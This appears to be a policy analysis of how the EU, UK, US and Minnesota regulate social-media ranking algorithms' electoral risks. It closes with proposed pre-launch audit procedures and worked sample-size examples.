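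The European Commission has issued guidelines on reducing risks to elections. According to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (2026), EU commissioner Michael McGrath said in November 2025 that platforms must assess disinformation risks linked to their recommender systems.

Platforms have interpreted electoral risk narrowly. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* reviewed the risk reports that platforms published in November 2025 and found that the platforms had made no substantive progress since their first reports in understanding and addressing risks to elections. The platforms still described these risks mainly as the work of "bad actors". A report written that way can cover fake accounts and foreign campaigns in detail but omit how the algorithm handles genuine posts by ordinary politicians, including whether it treats parties equally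 or affects hostility between them.

### The cases against X and TikTok

The Commission has investigated recommender systems at both companies. The table shows four matters and their latest known stage.

| Company | Subject | Opened | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Risks from its recommender systems | December 2023; extended January 2026 | No published finding on the recommender |
| X | Grok's functions, including sexual deepfakes | January 2026 | Undecided in early December 2026 |
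| TikTok | Addictive design, including its recommender | February 2024 | Preliminary finding of a breach, February 2026 |
| TikTok | "Rabbit holes" created by its recommender | February 2024 | Preliminary finding of a breach, November 2026 |

On 26 January 2026 the Commission extended its earlier case against X. It wanted to find out whether X had properly assessed and reduced all the systemic risks of its recommender systems, including the risks of switching to a Grok-based one, according to a statement quoted in CGTN's *EU investigates Grok and X's recommender systems* (2026). By Musk's account, the new system had already been running for about two months.

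The same day, the Commission opened a separate case about the Grok chatbot, which users had asked to undress people in photographs. The case will examine whether X sent regulators a special risk report before adding Grok's functions to its service, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports that failures would breach Articles 34, 35 and 42 of the Act.

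The Commission has publicly raised the lack of a pre-launch report only for Grok's functions. In the case on X's recommender system, it has asked more generally whether X assessed and reduced the risks, so it has not said whether replacing a whole ranking system counts as a critical change. Its eventual decision could settle that.

The Grok investigation was still undecided on 3 December, according to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). In July the Commission had approved X's plan for complying with EU rules, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026), but this did not end the Grok case.

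The TikTok findings are further advanced but do not concern elections. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok did not adequately assess how endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and its personalised recommender could harm users' wellbeing. It also found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. The Commission said TikTok needed to change its basic design, including the recommender.

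In November, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* added that TikTok's feed could lead people into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission says the system treats repeated viewing of distressing videos as a sign of interest and recommends more, much as critics say of political ranking. The preliminary finding covers both how TikTok assessed this risk and what it did to reduce it. TikTok disputes the finding, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026).

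Before the Commission makes a final decision on its preliminary findings, TikTok can examine the Commission's files and reply in writing, and the Commission consults the board of national regulators. If the Commission then confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to IT-Online.

The February finding offers a model for electoral cases because the Commission named specific measurements that TikTok should have considered. The Commission could likewise fault a platform for never checking each party's reach under a new algorithm. It might do so in the separate proceedings it opened against TikTok over election risks in December 2024, after the Romanian vote that a court annulled.

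MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reported in July that the Commission had found that Facebook and Instagram violated the DSA because of their addictive features, including personalised recommendations.

These cases have moved slowly. The Commission opened the TikTok investigation on 19 February 2024. It took almost two years to reach its finding on addictive design and another nine months to reach the one on rabbit holes. A national election campaign may last only a few weeks, so an investigation at this speed cannot correct a feed before polling day, although the threat of a fine may make a company more careful before a launch.

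### Britain's rule on live tests

British law takes a narrower approach, which uses tests that companies already run. The Online Safety Act 2023 covers "user-to-user" services, where people can encounter other users' posts. The UK government's *Online Safety Act Illegal Content Codes of Practice 2024 Explanatory Memorandum* (2024) explains that these services must take proportionate measures against illegal content, and that Ofcom, the communications regulator, recommends measures in codes of practice. The codes have been in force since 17 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Risk assessment provisions in Ofcom illegal content Codes of Practice*.

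Ofcom's *Service design and user choice* recommends that companies collect safety metrics alongside their usual ones when they test changes to their recommender systems on live users, so that they can see whether a change would expose people to more illegal content. The recommendation applies to services that already run such tests and have a medium or high risk of at least two kinds of illegal harm.

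In an invented example, one in every 10,000 posts that users view is illegal, and a new algorithm raises this share by 10%. A platform tests it for two weeks with a million users in each group, and each user views 25 posts a day. The old algorithm shows about 35,000 illegal posts and the new one about 38,500, a difference far too large to be chance. With 10,000 users in each group, the counts are about 350 and 385, and chance could easily produce that gap. A large platform can therefore detect small changes in how often users see rare content during an ordinary A/B test, if it can recognise the illegal posts.

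The same test could count attacks on the other party or false claims about candidates, but the British rule doesn't require that. Most political posts are lawful, even when they are insulting or misleading. If a new feed doubled one party's reach without increasing illegal content, the safety metrics would show no problem.

The rule also gives no protection when a company launches a change without a live test. In *Holes not fixed*, 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online, objected that under the final code even the largest and riskiest companies will not always have to include product test results in their risk assessments. It said such testing is common in most other industries.

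### The constitutional limit in the United States

An American law that set a standard for political balance in feeds would probably be unconstitutional. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that restricted how large platforms moderate and rank posts. The Texas law prohibited platforms from removing or demoting a post because of its viewpoint. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook, challenged both laws.

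In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court sent the cases back to lower courts, which had not examined everything the laws covered. The majority still explained how the First Amendment's protection of free speech applies to main feeds such as Facebook's.

The argument starts from older cases in which the Court held that a state can't force a newspaper to print a candidate's reply to criticism, or force parade organisers to admit a group whose message they reject. Facebook likewise combines other people's messages into a product of its own. When it uses its content rules to decide which posts to show and in what order, it makes choices about expression that the First Amendment protects.

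A state can sometimes regulate protected expression if it has a good enough reason. Texas wanted to correct the mix of viewpoints on the platforms. The Court said this would not be a good enough reason even under the more lenient of its two usual tests, because a state may not interfere with private speech to "advance its own vision of ideological balance". A law that required equal amplification for Republicans and Democrats would have much the same aim.

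The Court's majority said its ruling did not deal with feeds that respond "solely to how users act online", without any independent content standards. X's recommender is closer to this description than the Facebook feed the Court considered, because it uses a transformer to predict what users are likely to do from their behaviour. But X also chooses the weights, favours posts by mutual followers and filters some content, so it could still argue that its feed expresses the company's judgment. The EFF, a digital rights group, notes that the Court analysed only Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage.

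A compulsory test for ranking algorithms would also need a purpose other than balancing opinions. In an earlier dispute, the Supreme Court let the government require cable companies to carry local television stations because the aim was to keep those stations in business. Lawmakers would have to say what happens when an algorithm fails the test, and an order to change the ranking would be harder to defend than an order to publish the result. For the parts of the Florida and Texas laws that required platforms to explain individual decisions, the Court told the lower courts to ask whether the disclosures unduly burdened expression.

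Lower courts have since reached different results on harmful design. In December 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked an Arkansas law against designs and algorithms that platforms know can cause harm (Bloomberg Law, *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech*, 2025). The judge found that NetChoice was likely to win its free-speech challenge.

A Minnesota state judge let the state's lawsuit over TikTok's allegedly addictive design continue. The judge reasoned that the state objected to how the app's features facilitate known harm, not to specific content, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok*, 2026). That reasoning would be hard to extend to a claim about political balance, which depends on whose posts people see.

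### Minnesota's disclosure law

Minnesota has also required platforms to disclose how they rank posts and what their experiments find. The Minnesota Legislature's *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025) requires a platform to explain publicly how it assesses the quality of content and users' stated preferences, and how much weight it gives these assessments relative to other signals. The platform must also publish statistics on how much people use it, from typical users to the most active 0.1%. These figures would help outsiders investigate the influence of hyperactive accounts, which worried Facebook's staff in 2017.

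The most important part for testing is a duty to describe every product experiment on 1,000 or more users. The description must include results for posts that users call high or low quality, posts that do or don't match users' stated preferences, and posts that break the platform's rules. If such a law had applied to Facebook in 2018, the company would have had to publish some of the findings that the public learned from leaks.

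The law does not require a platform to run an experiment, publish the result before a launch, or report results by party or effects on turnout and hostility. A company could avoid the disclosure by limiting an experiment to 999 users, but with two equal groups it could then reliably detect only effects of about 0.18 standard deviations or more, nine times the 0.02 effect that would switch one voter in a hundred.

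The law took effect on 1 July 2025. NetChoice had sued the day before, arguing that the disclosures violate the First Amendment, according to the Star Tribune's *‘Speech-police regime’*. NetChoice (2025) lists only the complaint on its case page, last updated the day it sued. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138* has since amended the law. It keeps the duties on ranking and experiments and, from July 2027, also requires platforms to explain how they estimate users' ages.

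In the United States, even lawmakers may have to ask a company whether it assessed an experiment in advance. In August 2026, two senators wrote to TikTok about a report that it had withheld an algorithmic safety measure from millions of Americans to see whether the measure reduced engagement. *Blackburn, Blumenthal Press TikTok for Intentionally Withholding Safety Features From Children* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, lists their questions, including whether TikTok had assessed the risks beforehand and what it had found.

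### Objections and replies

Critics of the DSA object that companies assess themselves. Vergnolle points out that X never mentioned Grok as a risk in its three annual reports, although it had built the chatbot into its service. In one report, X described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial" problem but classified its spread as a low risk. A company that can leave a whole product out of its assessment could also leave out a change to its ranking, or test only for risks it expects to rate as low.

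Defenders of self-assessment can reply that it is only the first stage. The company has the data and knows its system, an independent auditor examines its compliance, and the Commission can investigate further. In the addictive design case, the Commission analysed TikTok's risk reports, internal data and documents, interviewed experts and reviewed scientific research. Its preliminary findings show that a regulator can challenge an inadequate assessment, although so far the Commission has done so only after the feature had reached the public.

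Lawsuits can also help outsiders check companies' risk assessments. Courts can compel companies to hand over internal documents, so outsiders can sometimes compare what a company told regulators with what its staff wrote. *Measuring Risk* (2026), from KGI, an institute at Georgetown University, compares Meta's and TikTok's European risk assessments with evidence from American court cases, mainly on the health of minors. This method works only when someone has sued over the relevant subject, and no similar body of evidence exists for the electoral effects of ranking.

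The public also sees the assessments late. X's *Report Setting Out the Results of Twitter International Unlimited Company Risk Assessment* (2023) is dated September 2023. *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms* (Bernard, 2024) dates its release to late November 2024, about 14 months later. The EU held parliamentary elections in June 2024, so voters and independent researchers could not use the report to question X beforehand.

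Companies have good reason to keep the details of a manipulation test private, but this doesn't justify withholding how widely each party's posts spread, which reveals little about their defences against it.

The objection about government power is harder to answer. Officials who can decide what endangers civic discourse might use that power against posts that criticise them, or press a platform to make changes before they open a formal case. Vergnolle notes that the US administration is pressing European regulators to scale back enforcement of the DSA. Some of the politicians behind that pressure also gain from the way platforms now distribute posts.

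European regulators say the law deals with systems, not individual opinions. In a report summarised by eucrim, they say that systemic risks concern a platform's design, functioning and large-scale effects. This limits what officials can demand about any single post. Their decisions can still have political effects, because a finding that a feed gives one party too much reach would concern the feed's design but also affect that party's chances.

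A law that requires only disclosure gives officials less control, since it sets no target for any party. NetChoice argues that even disclosure lets Minnesota pressure companies into ranking posts as the state prefers, exposes their trade secrets, and burdens them excessively by requiring worldwide data. X published its ranking weights in August 2026, so the trade-secret argument is weaker for weights than it was when NetChoice sued. The argument is stronger for unreleased features, because describing every large experiment could show competitors what a company plans to launch.

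## Proposals for a pre-launch benchmark

The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess electoral risks but does not prescribe a method. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) offers auditors a decision-tree toolkit for assessing effects on fundamental rights under the Act, and describes how to turn the legal duty into a practical evaluation as still under-specified. Researchers have proposed several ways to fill this gap, mostly for algorithms already in use, but a company could apply the same methods to a version it has not yet released.

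### Comparing feeds for altered users

Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, designed an audit for rules that say an algorithm should behave similarly for two kinds of user. One of their examples is that medical advice about Covid-19 should not depend on whether the user leans left or right. An electoral version could say the same about posts explaining how to vote. The audit has four steps:

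1. The auditor invents pairs of users who differ only in one detail, such as political leaning.
2. The algorithm produces a feed for each user.
3. The auditor summarises each feed in one or more numbers, such as the average leaning of its posts.
4. The algorithm fails if the two summaries differ by more than chance would normally produce.

With a single number and a 5% false-alarm rate, the algorithm fails when

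difference ≥ 1.96 × SD of the posts × √(2 ÷ number of posts per feed)

If each feed has 50 posts, scored from −1 (left) to 1 (right) with an SD of 0.5, the limit on the difference between the two users' average scores is about 0.20. If one user's feed averages −0.10 and the other's averages 0.15, the difference is 0.25 and the algorithm fails.

The audit needs no real users because Cen and Shah use an imaginary "most gullible user", who learns as much as possible from the feed and has no other influences. If this person's decisions would not reveal which feed they had read, other people's should not either. This gives a limit on influence under the model's assumptions, not a measurement of persuasion, and Cen and Shah ran no experiments. A summary that records only political leaning would miss a difference in anger. The 5% rate would be only approximate, because the calculation is based on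 posts being independent draws, whereas real feeds often hold back a second post by the same author.

A platform can pass Cen and Shah's test by making its feeds more varied. In the example above, raising the SD from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the limit to 0.31, so the same difference of 0.25 passes. Cen and Shah see this as a benefit because it rewards platforms for showing people a wider range of views. In an election it is also a loophole, because the average tilt has not changed.

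Testing many pairs also makes a false alarm more likely. With 100 independent pairs and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, an algorithm that treats everyone alike would fail at least one test 99% of the time. Cen and Shah let the auditor tolerate a set share of failures. If the auditor allowed ten, such an algorithm would fail the audit only about 1% of the time.

In *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023) replaced the second invented user with a baseline feed for the same user, such as a chronological one. They argue that a single standard for everybody would move power over content from companies to lawmakers, whereas this baseline depends on each user's own choices. They acknowledge that someone who follows conspiracy theorists has a baseline full of conspiracy theories, and that a ranked feed could match it and still pass the audit,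 so they recommend combining the audit with other rules.

### Giving auditors access to the scores

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2022), in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*, proposed that platforms let approved auditors query their predictions without seeing the code or users' private data. They worked out the details for job advertisements. For a political post, the steps would be:

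1. The auditor uploads the post, such as a candidate's appeal for votes, and a list of volunteers from each party.
2. The platform calculates the post's relevance score for each volunteer, holding temporary factors such as the time of day constant.
3. The platform makes a histogram of each group's scores and adds random noise to it.
4. The auditor compares the two histograms.

The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what a result can reveal about one person, set by a number called ε. Adding or removing one person's data can make any given result at most e^ε times as likely, or about 10.5% more likely when ε is 0.1. At that setting, the noise typically changes each bar of the histogram by about 14 people. This hardly matters for a bar of 2,000 people, but it could hide a real difference in a bar of 30. *The Accountability Paradox* (2025) also warns that such noise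 could hide small effects in minority groups, which in an election could include supporters of small parties.

Imana and colleagues calculated that, with the noise, their test of job advertisements would need about four times as many people in typical conditions, and at most 6.34 times as many. A political test would need its own calculation. Each query also uses up some of the privacy protection, so auditors could not query the same volunteers indefinitely.

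Advertisers can already upload customer lists to the major platforms, so part of the technology exists. *The Accountability Paradox* estimates that a major platform would need 6 to 12 months of engineering to build a privacy-protected interface. A company that started two months before an election would not finish in time, but it could reuse the interface afterwards.

This method tests scores rather than whole feeds. A post can score equally well with both parties' supporters and still reach only one group, because the other group's feeds contain higher-scoring posts. Auditors would also need to replay complete feeds.

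The method also depends on the platform running the same algorithm for auditors as for users. Imana and colleagues argue that legal penalties would discourage cheating, citing the consequences Volkswagen faced for violating emissions rules. But Volkswagen's cars passed official tests for years because their software recognised the tests, so a platform might also cheat for years without being caught. Platforms can also make honest mistakes, as when Facebook accidentally gave researchers faulty data, which undermined the work that relied on it.

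### Audits that model users

The audits that the DSA already requires rely heavily on methods from financial auditing. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, examined how the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok covered the rules on transparency, minors and advertising. The auditors' standard techniques included inspecting records, interviewing managers and watching someone carry out a procedure. These techniques work well for accounting controls that stay the same until somebody changes them, but poorly for a ranking model that keeps responding to its users.

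Documents can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of TikTok accounts that had never posted a comment. TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed them with "You commented on similar videos". Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors simulate users and record what the algorithm does.

Morosini and colleagues define what such a simulation should measure. They treat the algorithm as an unknown rule that uses a person's visible details and history to set the probability of showing each post. If π is the person's way of behaving and Y is an outcome, such as the share of toxic posts, then changing a visible detail from s₀ to s₁ has the effect

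Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

where E is the average over many runs. The behaviour π is the same in both terms. Many audits compare users who differ in both their details and their behaviour, so they cannot tell which of the two the platform responded to.

In a launch test, s₀ and s₁ can stand for the old and new algorithms. The company runs the same simulated people through both, so any difference in the results comes from the algorithm. A company can copy an account's history and run it through both versions within minutes, while outsiders have to build up each account's history on the live platform.

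### The Rathenau Instituut's recommendations

In a report for the Rathenau Instituut, which advises the Dutch parliament on technology, Ex and colleagues list ten possible changes to ranking. They suggest that parliament ask each platform whether it has tested these changes and why it has not adopted them. One is a "circuit breaker", an extra check before a post can go viral. Another would give new accounts less reach just before an election, which would hinder networks of fake accounts but also every genuine new user.

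Under the proposals, platforms would also publish the combined results of A/B tests and long-term holdouts, along with their ranking weights and the measures they use to judge new designs. Risk reports would use transparent criteria so that outsiders could compare them over time. Most of this information would arrive after a launch, but it would still help with the next one, because a regulator who knew how much ordinary updates change each party's reach could recognise an unusual one.

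The Dutch coalition agreement of 2026 promises to ban "addictive, polarising and anti-democratic algorithms". Unless someone defines a measure and a threshold, nobody can say which algorithms the ban covers.

### A standing panel of volunteers

The browser-extension experiments suggest another tool, a permanent panel of volunteers who agree to use unreleased ranking algorithms. Stray and colleagues had to recruit thousands of people for a single project. Ceren Budak, who described that project in an April 2026 lecture, said outcome measures were difficult to construct and also mentioned the reliance on toxicity scores, the engineering work and the coordination between institutions. A standing panel could spread the recruitment and other work over many tests, and its members would already have answered a baseline survey.

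A browser extension can rearrange only the posts that a platform has already sent. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) explains that this makes moving posts up harder than moving them down. A company could avoid this limit by giving panel members the new feed in its own app, which would also cover phones.

Panel members would gradually become less typical, since they could carry the effects of one test into the next. In the 2023 experiment on X, people who had tried the algorithm appeared to keep following accounts they had found through it. The organisers would need to replace some members regularly and keep others who had never received a test feed.

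### An illustrative procedure

The procedure below illustrates how these proposals could be combined. It is not an existing standard, and the platform, ranking change, dates and limits are invented. The platform has 20 million users in a country with 200 regions and two main parties, A and B. Nine weeks before a national election, its engineers want to double the weight that the ranking algorithm gives to replies.

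| Stage | Days before the vote | What testers measure | Who sees the result | What stops the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored-data check | 63–61 | Each party's reach; views of false voting instructions; the effect of fake likes; scores for the same post under different authors' names | Company and independent auditor; electoral commission for voting instructions | One party gains more than 10% relative to the other; false instructions or fake likes gain reach; a named author gets an unexplained boost |
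| Simulation | 60–57 | Toxic replies and changes in what simulated politicians post | Company and auditor | A fault that engineers can reproduce on stored data |
| Volunteer panel | 56–29 | Hostility between parties, opinions, voting intentions and knowledge of voting rules | Auditor, then company; public at the end of the stage | The panel cannot rule out a rise in hostility of 0.03 SD |
| Small live test | 28–15 | Actual reach, reports, blocks and views of false voting instructions | Company and auditor daily; public at the end of the stage | Any limit from the stored-data check |
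| Release in half the regions | 14 to election day, then eight more weeks | Local politicians' posts, hostility, turnout and votes | Auditor and electoral commission; public after the vote | Before the vote, any limit from the live test; afterwards, a clear rise in attacks or hostility |
| Holdout group | One year from national release | Opinions, hostility and accounts followed | Auditor; public every three months | Too late to stop the launch, but a clear harm triggers a review of the weights |

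Suppose that in a replay of the last campaign, the new weights raise Party A's reach by 6% and Party B's by 2%. A's reach then grows about 4% relative to B's (1.06/1.02 − 1), which is within the limit. Hostile posts' share of all views of political posts rises from 10% to 12%. The replay cannot show how people would react, so the increase does not stop the launch, but it makes hostility the main outcome for the volunteer panel. The auditor publishes the panel's analysis plan before the panel starts.

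A replay covers only the first days of a new feed. Eckles gives the example of a user whose relative posts constantly about politics and occasionally about fishing. The ranked feed shows the user mostly the fishing posts. A chronological feed would at first show more of the political posts, but the user might then unfollow the relative and see fewer of them than before. The later stages involve real people, so they can detect such reactions.

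If the agents in the simulation become more hostile, the panel survey gets extra questions about what angered people, but the simulation result alone is not enough to stop the launch.

### How many volunteers the panel needs

A baseline survey reduces the usual requirement of 15.7/d² people per group, because testers can adjust for the differences that people brought with them:

n = 15.7 × (1 − r²) ÷ d²

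Here d is again the effect in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between people's answers before and after the test. Without a baseline survey, r is zero. The 15.7 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance of detecting the effect, and the 2 allows for random variation in both groups.

| Effect | No baseline survey | Correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.9 |
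|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 SD | 1,100 | 560 | 210 |
| 0.03 SD | 17,400 | 8,900 | 3,300 |
| 0.02 SD | 39,300 | 20,000 | 7,500 |

The effect in the top row corresponds to the shift in opinions when people switched to X's algorithmic feed in 2023. The effect in the middle row is close to the fall in polarization in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. A baseline survey reduces the number of participants needed for that row by four-fifths, but only if people's answers before and after have a correlation of about 0.9. That is plausible for an index of many questions over a few weeks, but optimistic for a single question.

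The panel in the example has 3,300 people per group at the end. If a fifth drop out, each group has to start with about 4,100. If members used the new feed for only half their time on the platform, the effect might be half as large, and the panel would then need four times as many people.

A finding of "no significant effect" should not count as a pass, because a small enough panel would nearly always produce one. Under the stricter rule in the example, an algorithm passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies below a rise of 0.03 SD. With 3,300 people per group and a correlation of 0.9, the interval extends about 0.021 SD either side of the estimate. An estimated rise of 0.005 SD would therefore pass, but one of 0.015 SD would fail, even though it is not statistically significant, because the true rise could be as large as 0.036 SD.

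Under this rule, a change with no effect on hostility would still fail about one time in five by chance. A company could reduce that risk by recruiting more people for the test, but it could not retest the same change until it passed.

### From individual users to whole regions

If the change passes, the company gives it to 200,000 randomly chosen users, 1% of the total, and compares them with another 200,000 who don't get it. With groups this large, the company can reliably detect effects as small as about 0.009 SD in server records. If only 5% of users answer a survey, the groups shrink to 10,000 and the smallest detectable effect rises to about 0.04 SD. The live test is therefore good for finding technical faults and changes in reach, but the panel is still better for measuring hostility.

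Neither stage shows how politicians would adapt, or how users would influence one another, if everyone had the new feed. Piccardi and colleagues note that browser extensions cannot change the feeds of whole groups at once. A platform can do so by launching the new feed region by region.

The company pairs regions with similar past results and randomly chooses which region in each pair gets the new feed first. Friends, local candidates and local journalists then mostly see the same version of the feed. The comparison still misses some spillover, because people have friends in other regions and national politicians write for the whole country.

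For votes, the sample size is now the number of regions, not the number of users. Suppose the change in a party's vote share since the last election varies between regions with an SD of 3 percentage points. With 100 regions in each group, the test can reliably detect an effect of about 1.2 points. Detecting 0.3 points would take about 1,570 regions in each group, more than this country has. Comparing paired regions would help, but the test would still detect only large effects in the official results.

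The regional stage is more useful for studying what politicians write. If the share of local politicians' posts that attack opponents has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across regions, the same 200 regions are enough to detect a difference of about 4 points. Two weeks is too short for most campaigns to change their habits, so this stage continues after the election. A company could also postpone the whole stage until after the vote to avoid experimenting on the election, but then it couldn't compare votes.

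When the remaining regions get the new feed, the platform keeps 1% of existing users and 1% of new accounts on the old weights for a year. If a tenth of the 200,000 existing users in this holdout group answer surveys, their 20,000 responses are enough to detect a difference of 0.03 SD from an equally large group on the new feed, without a baseline survey. Like Twitter's holdout group, this one cannot show how the new feed changes what everyone writes.

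### Objections and replies

Ranking models retrain constantly, some daily, so a pass could soon be out of date. Solarova and colleagues make a similar criticism of audits that examine a system at a single moment. The cheaper stages can run again whenever the model changes. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) points out that an audit which uses only an algorithm's inputs and outputs still works if the algorithm changes over time. Repeated checks need stricter limits, though, because a daily check with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms in nine weeks. The panel cannot run every day, so the company would repeat it only after a large change or when small changes had added up to one.

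Companies may also design their algorithms to pass the test. For example, an algorithm could replace posts that the hostility classifier recognises with sarcastic attacks that it misses. Cen and Shah acknowledge that a company could make their audit ineffective by the way it chooses to describe posts. The best defence is to publish the measures but keep the test posts secret, replace those posts often, and survey thousands of volunteers about how they feel about the other party, because their answers are harder to game than a classifier.

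The auditor may also have reasons to be lenient. Solarova and colleagues warn that auditors can become financially dependent on the platforms they examine. They mention two remedies that have received little attention, rotating the audit firms or paying auditors from public funds.

A company could pass the test honestly, and its owner could still change the ranking weights the next morning. To catch this, the auditor could keep a copy of the approved system, rerun 1,000 randomly chosen feed requests on it each day, and compare the results with what users received. If a secret boost put the owner's posts into an extra 2% of feeds, about 20 of the 1,000 would show it. The company would have to give the auditor each retrained model, so that ordinary retraining did not look like tampering. The check could expose a secret change within days, while people were still deciding how to vote, though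 it would not prevent one.

The objection about small effects is harder to overcome. A shift of 0.03 SD in vote choice means that 1.5% of users switch parties. If half of all voters use the platform, the margin between the parties moves by 1.5 points, which would decide many close elections. A shift of 0.01 SD would move the margin by half a point, and a test with the example's panel could easily miss it. Passing the test can therefore rule out large harms, but it doesn't show that a feed will leave the result unchanged. Companies should publish the smallest effect that each test could reliably detect, so that nobody mistakes a pass for proof of neutrality.

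Delaying a launch can do harm, because the old algorithm may be worse than the new one, and nine weeks of testing could keep it in place throughout a campaign. Strict rules could also discourage companies from running experiments at all, which worried Eckles. A sensible procedure would require more testing for larger changes. A 10% adjustment to one weight might need only the stored-data check, while a new ranking model would need every stage. A company could immediately release repairs that restore an approved version. It could also take emergency measures against violence or false voting instructions without delay, provided it recorded them and tested them afterwards.

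The most political objection is that whoever sets the threshold gains power over elections. A limit that looks neutral can protect an existing bias. Suppose the old algorithm amplifies Party A 36% more than Party B, and a new one treats them equally. Party A's reach relative to Party B's would fall by about 26%, so the 10% limit in the example would block the improvement. An exception for changes that make amplification more equal would need an agreed baseline.

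Cen, Mądry and Shah propose taking the baseline from each user's choices, but this does not settle how far a feed may depart from it. The law could let companies set these limits but require them to publish the limits before a test and the results afterwards. Companies already make political choices when they set ranking weights. Under such a law, voters and parties could see which limits a company had chosen and whether it had kept to them.
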